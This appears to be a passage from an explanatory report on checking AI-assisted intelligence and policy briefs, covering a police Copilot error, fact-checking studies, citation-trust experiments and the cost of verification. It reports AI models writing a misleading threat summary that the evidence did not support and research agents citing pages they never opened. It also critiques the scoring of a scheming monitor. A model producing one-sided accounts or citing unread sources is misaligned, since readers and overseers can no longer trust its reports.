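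The item would have started as a 6 because nobody had confirmed it. A 6 means that the item needs checking, which was easy in this case. An analyst who failed to find the match in either club's results would have changed the grade to 5 and removed the item. Agreement from a second chatbot would not have justified changing the grade to 1, because the two could share the same sources or make the same mistake, and a confident tone does not count as confirmation either.

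Grading works only if every item is graded, and part of the force's report had bypassed the people responsible for validating intelligence. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate's later recommendations include quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence, and guidance that members of safety groups should declare their use of AI and always have a person verify its output. Declarations alone would probably not have prevented this error, because the use of Copilot was apparently unauthorised and undisclosed. Requiring an original source for every factual claim would have caught the match, whichever tool had produced it.

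The same practice reveals a weakness in the scheming monitor, whose single score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A post can score 5 because the evidence is partial, because the behaviour is minor or because there are doubts about credibility. A well-documented trivial incident can therefore get the same score as a poorly documented alarming one, though someone deciding whether to raise an alarm needs to tell them apart.

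With separate grades, a screenshot from an unknown X user might start as F6. The matplotlib incident would get a 1 for credibility, since people on both sides of the dispute confirmed the main facts. A third grade could record how serious the incident was. An analyst preparing the Monday brief could mark the ministry's press release A1 as evidence of its position on the AI bill, and the anonymous official's account F6 until someone confirms it.

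### Few tests of complete systems

The scheming monitor at least had a published test. Researchers often warn that language models may invent facts in OSINT work, but they have rarely measured how often this happens in a complete system, from the first search to the final report. Most measurements come from general question answering, and research on AI for OSINT has focused more on collecting and analysing information than on verifying it.

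*Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, by Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues, illustrates how limited the available tests are. For this comparison, presented at a European cyber security conference in 2026, the researchers invented an organisation called the CtrlZ Society and created a small set of evidence about it, including social media posts, a news article and its website's registration record. They asked eight models, including Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, to investigate.

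All eight models denied that the group had links to foreign intelligence services, for which there was no evidence. They also rejected a suggestion that it was an extremist organisation, although the results table records Mistral as only partly resisting this. But many inferred that the group might be in Iceland because of the company that had registered its web address. They only admitted this could be wrong when the researchers asked about possible mistakes.

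The task most relevant to the police case was to write a summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat, which the evidence didn't support. According to the paper's text, most models refused, but in its table five of the eight (Gemini, Meta's model, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) wrote a misleading account. Some of these models had just judged the group harmless. An officer who asks for "a summary of the threat from away fans" could get a similarly one-sided answer, whereas asking "what happened, who was responsible and what is disputed?" leaves room for evidence on both sides.

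The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers supplied all the documents, so the test didn't cover live searching. They also used only one organisation and rated the models as high, medium or low on most tasks. Baloyi and colleagues therefore give examples of how models can fail, but no error rate that a police force or an incident monitor could use.

A more useful test would use several hundred past questions to which investigators now know the answers, including some about events that never happened. The agent would search the live web, and people would check each claim in its reports against original records. The test would need to use events that received little coverage, or saved copies of the web from before the answer came out, so that the agent couldn't just find the later correction. For West Midlands Police, even a small test with 40 past fixtures and ten invented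 ones would have given some idea of whether Copilot could reliably answer questions about football matches.

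## Studies of people and programs that check the output

Nobody at West Midlands Police caught the invented football match before it reached the safety committee. The usual advice is to have a person or a second model check an AI tool's output, and researchers have begun to measure how many mistakes these checkers make.

### Specialists against hidden answers

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists can check AI research reports in their own fields, including public health, education and control theory. Each was a PhD-level researcher who had published on the topic as first author. They proposed six research questions, deep research models wrote a report on each, and the specialists picked the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers then drew 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong.

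The researchers also mixed in claims they already knew to be correct or incorrect, which made up a quarter of what each specialist saw. The test set has 143 of these hidden claims. The researchers made 120 of them by introducing an error into a real sentence, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims that they had confirmed in the cited source. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

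Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%) correctly. Assuming that any rejection of a false claim counted as correct, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were planted errors. The specialists must have let through at least 33 of those errors, and as many as 56 if they judged all the true claims correctly.

Their task was harder than most checks of a policy brief because they had to judge each claim against the wider scientific literature, which could take hours. Checking whether a press release supports a sentence about a ministry takes less expertise, so the 60.8% figure doesn't apply there. It does show that a qualified and motivated reader can miss a large share of errors. Apart from the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported, though the researchers had deliberately picked risky claims.

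### Reviewing an objection

The same researchers then tried a method they call audit-then-score. It treats the specialists' labels as a first draft:

1. A program checks every claim and reaches its own verdict.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits evidence for changing it.
3. The specialist compares the two arguments and keeps or changes the label.
4. The researchers score the program against the revised labels.

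Over three rounds with increasingly strong programs, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The paper's percentages for the first round convert to these numbers of claims:

| Specialist alone | Program | Specialist after review | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
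| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

With the program's help, the specialists were right on 80% of the claims, which was better than either they or the program (73%) did alone. They accepted 32 of its 40 correct objections, and it misled them only four times. But they fixed none of the 16 errors they shared with the program, because a claim came up for review only when they and the program disagreed.

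Part of the improvement could have come from the specialists looking at the claims again, since no comparison group of specialists did so without seeing the program's arguments. The stronger programs in later rounds probably helped too, but by then the specialists also knew the reports better.

An analyst could copy the method by having a second model check the Monday brief and then reviewing its objections. The analyst should also read some of the claims the second model accepted. It may not be necessary to review every objection. When Huang and colleagues used their data to simulate reviewing only a random three quarters of the disagreements, final accuracy was 89.5%, almost as high as when all of them were reviewed.

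### A program as the only checker

The researchers' own program, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and generates follow-up questions about each one. It judged 83.4% of the claims in the test set correctly with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Older fact-checking programs, which mostly look for a matching snippet, judged 53–59% correctly. With GPT-4.1, about one in seven of the claims that DeepFact-Eval passed were unsupported.

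Checking cost $1.16 per claim, or about $46 for a brief with 40 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

These scores may overstate the program's accuracy. DeepFact-Eval supplied the objections in two of the three rounds that produced the final labels, so the labels partly reflect its own arguments. The paper acknowledges that labels can drift towards a program's style of reasoning, and describes plans for experts to re-check them periodically. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims that the program had no part in labelling, it matched 84.6% of the labels.

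### Partly true claims in policy reports

RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a test closer to policy work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to judge whether claims were faithful to RAND's publications. The systems' overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

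Some details come from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a summary of the full report written by ChatGPT, so they are less certain. According to this summary, the test had 240 claims about 14 reports, and each claim belonged to one of six categories:

- stated explicitly in the report
- not stated, but a fair inference from it
- partly true
- a point on which the report gives differing positions
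- contradicted by the report
- unsupported by the report

OpenAI's o3 drafted the claims and 16 experts validated them. RAND says its researchers had to correct the drafts substantially because o3 did not write complex claims well.

The summary gives results for three ways of supplying the documents. A standard system that retrieves relevant passages scored 48%. GraphRAG, which first organises the documents into a network of connected topics, scored 54%. A system that fitted long documents into the model's input scored 53%. With 240 claims, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the test doesn't establish which design is best.

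Random guessing among six equally common categories would score about 17%, so the systems did much better than chance. When the researchers reduced the categories to true and false, accuracy rose to 75–80%, but random guessing would then score 50%. Correcting for chance the way kappa does gives scores of 0.38–0.45 for six categories and 0.50–0.60 for two, so the simpler question was easier, but by less than the raw percentages suggest. If some categories were more common than others, always choosing the most common one would beat random guessing, and the corrected scores would be lower.

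One of the summary's examples is a claim that several listed signs of stress among teachers had all increased by a statistically significant amount. An expert marked it partly true because the report did not describe one of the signs, difficulty coping, as significant, but GraphRAG marked it true. A checker with this weakness could approve the sentence "The unions, the opposition and the regulator want the bill withdrawn" when the regulator wants only a delay.

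Some mistakes on this test do little harm, such as confusing an explicit statement with a fair inference, but passing a half-true claim can mislead a minister. According to the summary, RAND did not have experts label the same claims independently to measure their agreement, so it's hard to know how far 54% falls short of what a person would achieve.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. The models predicted the ratings poorly, even with web search. A second model checking the output may therefore be more useful for finding claims that need attention than for deciding how true they are.

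### A fixed checklist

Two judges can also disagree because they apply different criteria. In *OpenBioRQ*, the study of unsolved biomedical questions, language models first graded answers on broad qualities. The correlation between judges was only 0.35, where 1 would mean they ranked the answers identically. It rose to 0.82 when the judges used a checklist written in advance for each question.

A strong model drafts each checklist once, with five to eight items that stay fixed during grading. Each item specifies something the answer must mention, an uncertainty it must acknowledge, a claim it must support with evidence, or a mistake it must avoid. For a question about treating Alzheimer's disease through the brain's waste-clearance system, one item requires the answer to acknowledge that no such therapy has entered a trial for the disease.

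Items have weights from 1 to 3. The judge gives 1 for an item the answer meets, 0.5 for a partial success and 0 for a failure, and the score is a weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights

A checklist for the brief on the AI bill could look like this:

| Item | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the committee vote | 3 | 1 |
| Acknowledges that the ministry has not published a position | 2 | 0.5 |
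| Cites an official record for each party's position | 3 | 0 |
| Avoids describing proposed amendments as adopted | 2 | 1 |

The score is (3 + 1 + 0 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. The verdicts are more useful than the total because they show the analyst that the parties' positions still need official sources.

A checklist makes judges more consistent, but they will all repeat any mistake it contains. *OpenBioRQ* has this risk because the model that drafted its checklists used AI-written reference answers as background. An LLM judge rated about 74% of the citations in those answers as not supporting the claims. No medical experts have yet tested whether the checklist scores are right.

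The study's citation results also show why agreement between two models is weak evidence. The 15.9% rate of unsupported citations came from one judge model, and a second model's rate was 10.6%. The two models' chance-corrected agreement on individual citations was 0.76. In a preliminary check by non-experts, agreement between people and models was 0.29 to 0.51. The models agreed more with each other than with the people, though either side could be wrong.

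### Trusting a link without opening it

Readers can catch a bad citation only by looking at the source, and several experiments suggest that most rarely do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw links taken at random from other people's questions.

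People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. People checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but checking may not be the cause, since sceptical people may check more often.

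In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment, mostly on policy questions about topics such as gun control, immigration and inflation. Their 4,927 participants were representative of American adults. Adding references to an AI answer raised trust in it about as much when the references were invented or broken as when they were valid. The effect was weaker among more educated people, so it may be smaller for policy analysts, but the experiment did not test professionals whose job was to check the answer.

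Asking people to assess accuracy may not be enough to make them open the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The sample is too small for the exact rates to be reliable, but the pattern matches the larger studies.

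The agent may not have opened the page either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often research agents opened the links they cited. The range across sets of questions was 16–30% for OpenAI's Sol, 9–19% for OpenAI's smaller model Luna, 1.1–3.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.2–2.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The text in a search result can be enough to support a claim, so an unopened link isn't necessarily a bad citation. But a reader who assumes the agent has read all 40 pages cited in a brief will usually be wrong.

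Other experiments found that sources can help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, some of them wrong. Clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Explanations without sources made them rely more on both. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), readers rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate when they saw citations that led to the steps of a data analysis than when they saw the computer code or no explanation.

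The different tasks may explain the different results. Kim's participants had to answer a question themselves, which gave them a reason to use the sources, while Li and Aral's only had to rate an answer. How easily readers can get to the evidence probably matters too. The effects can also be small. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested how 5,151 people responded to labels showing sources or confidence, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The labels slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

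For a policy team, this suggests having the checker answer a question from each source, such as "What does the ministry ask parliament to do?", before reading the brief's version. A checker asked to "look over the citations" can too easily approve a list of plausible links.

### What policy researchers delegate

Checking takes less time when analysts use AI only for minor tasks. In *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, researchers at UK think tanks reported that people still develop the ideas and policy proposals, with only some support from AI. They worried most that inappropriate use would lower the quality of analysis and therefore of the proposals based on it. Some also worried that their organisations had no concrete rules for using AI.

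For the study, researchers sent survey invitations to 554 people at 94 think tanks and interviewed eight analysts in depth. Self-reports may understate AI use, especially where an employer has no clear rules and people are unsure what they can admit. An analyst who considers summarising a "menial" task may not mention using AI for it, although a bad summary of a bill can affect everything written afterwards.

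In a survey of researchers by *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The samples are small, and academics aren't policy analysts. But peer review is supposed to be a check, and a policy brief that a colleague looks over may get less attention.

### Checking 40 citations

Suppose 30 of the Monday brief's 40 citations lead to short pages that take three minutes each to check, and ten lead to transcripts or long reports that take 15 minutes each. Checking them all takes 90 + 150 = 240 minutes, or four hours. Technical claims could take much longer. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all the rounds. At that rate, 40 claims would take about 17 hours.

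An analyst without four hours might check ten citations at random. If 20% are faulty, the brief contains eight bad citations and 32 good ones. The chance that the first one drawn is good is 32 in 40. If it is, the chance for the next is 31 in 39, and so on:

(32 ÷ 40) × (31 ÷ 39) × … × (23 ÷ 31) ≈ 7.6%

The analyst therefore has about a 92% chance of finding at least one bad citation, so a sample of ten is a good test of whether the brief has a serious problem. It is a poor way to fix the problem, because on average the sample will contain only two of the eight bad citations, leaving six in the brief.

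Random checks also give no priority to the most important citations. Suppose the brief concludes that the bill will fail, based on three claims: that the governing party has split, that the opposition will vote against it, and that the vote is next week. If each claim has one citation, a random sample of ten has about a 1% chance of including all three and a 41% chance of including none.

The analyst should therefore check every claim the conclusion depends on, and any that would embarrass the organisation or harm someone if it were wrong. Checking a random sample of the rest then gives an idea of their quality. If the sample contains several faults, the analyst needs to check the remaining claims or drop them.

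### When checking costs more than research

Checking a draft can still be quicker than starting from nothing, because the agent has already found many of the pages and put them in order. Suppose an analyst would need 12 hours to research and write the brief alone. With an agent's draft, the analyst has to check the citations, spend perhaps 20 minutes repairing each faulty one, and search separately for what the agent missed:

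| Task | 8 faulty citations | 20 faulty citations |
|---|---|---|
| Check 40 citations | 4 h | 4 h |
| Repair the faulty ones | 2 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min |
| Search for omissions | 2 h | 2 h |
| Total | 8 h 40 min | 12 h 40 min |

The draft saves more than three hours if 20% of the citations are faulty but loses time if half of them are. These times are invented, and none of the studies described here compared checking a draft with doing the research from scratch. An analyst can find out whether drafts save time by timing both methods for a few weeks, including the time spent correcting the drafts.

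Exact quotes and automatic link checks make a draft quicker to verify. They save less time when the sources are long or in a language the analyst can't read, or when the claims depend on combining many documents.

Doing the research from scratch also teaches an analyst who matters in a debate and which sources are usually reliable. Someone who has only checked the agent's briefs may not notice when one leaves out a major union. When an analyst needs a single fact that is on an official website, asking an agent first only adds a step.
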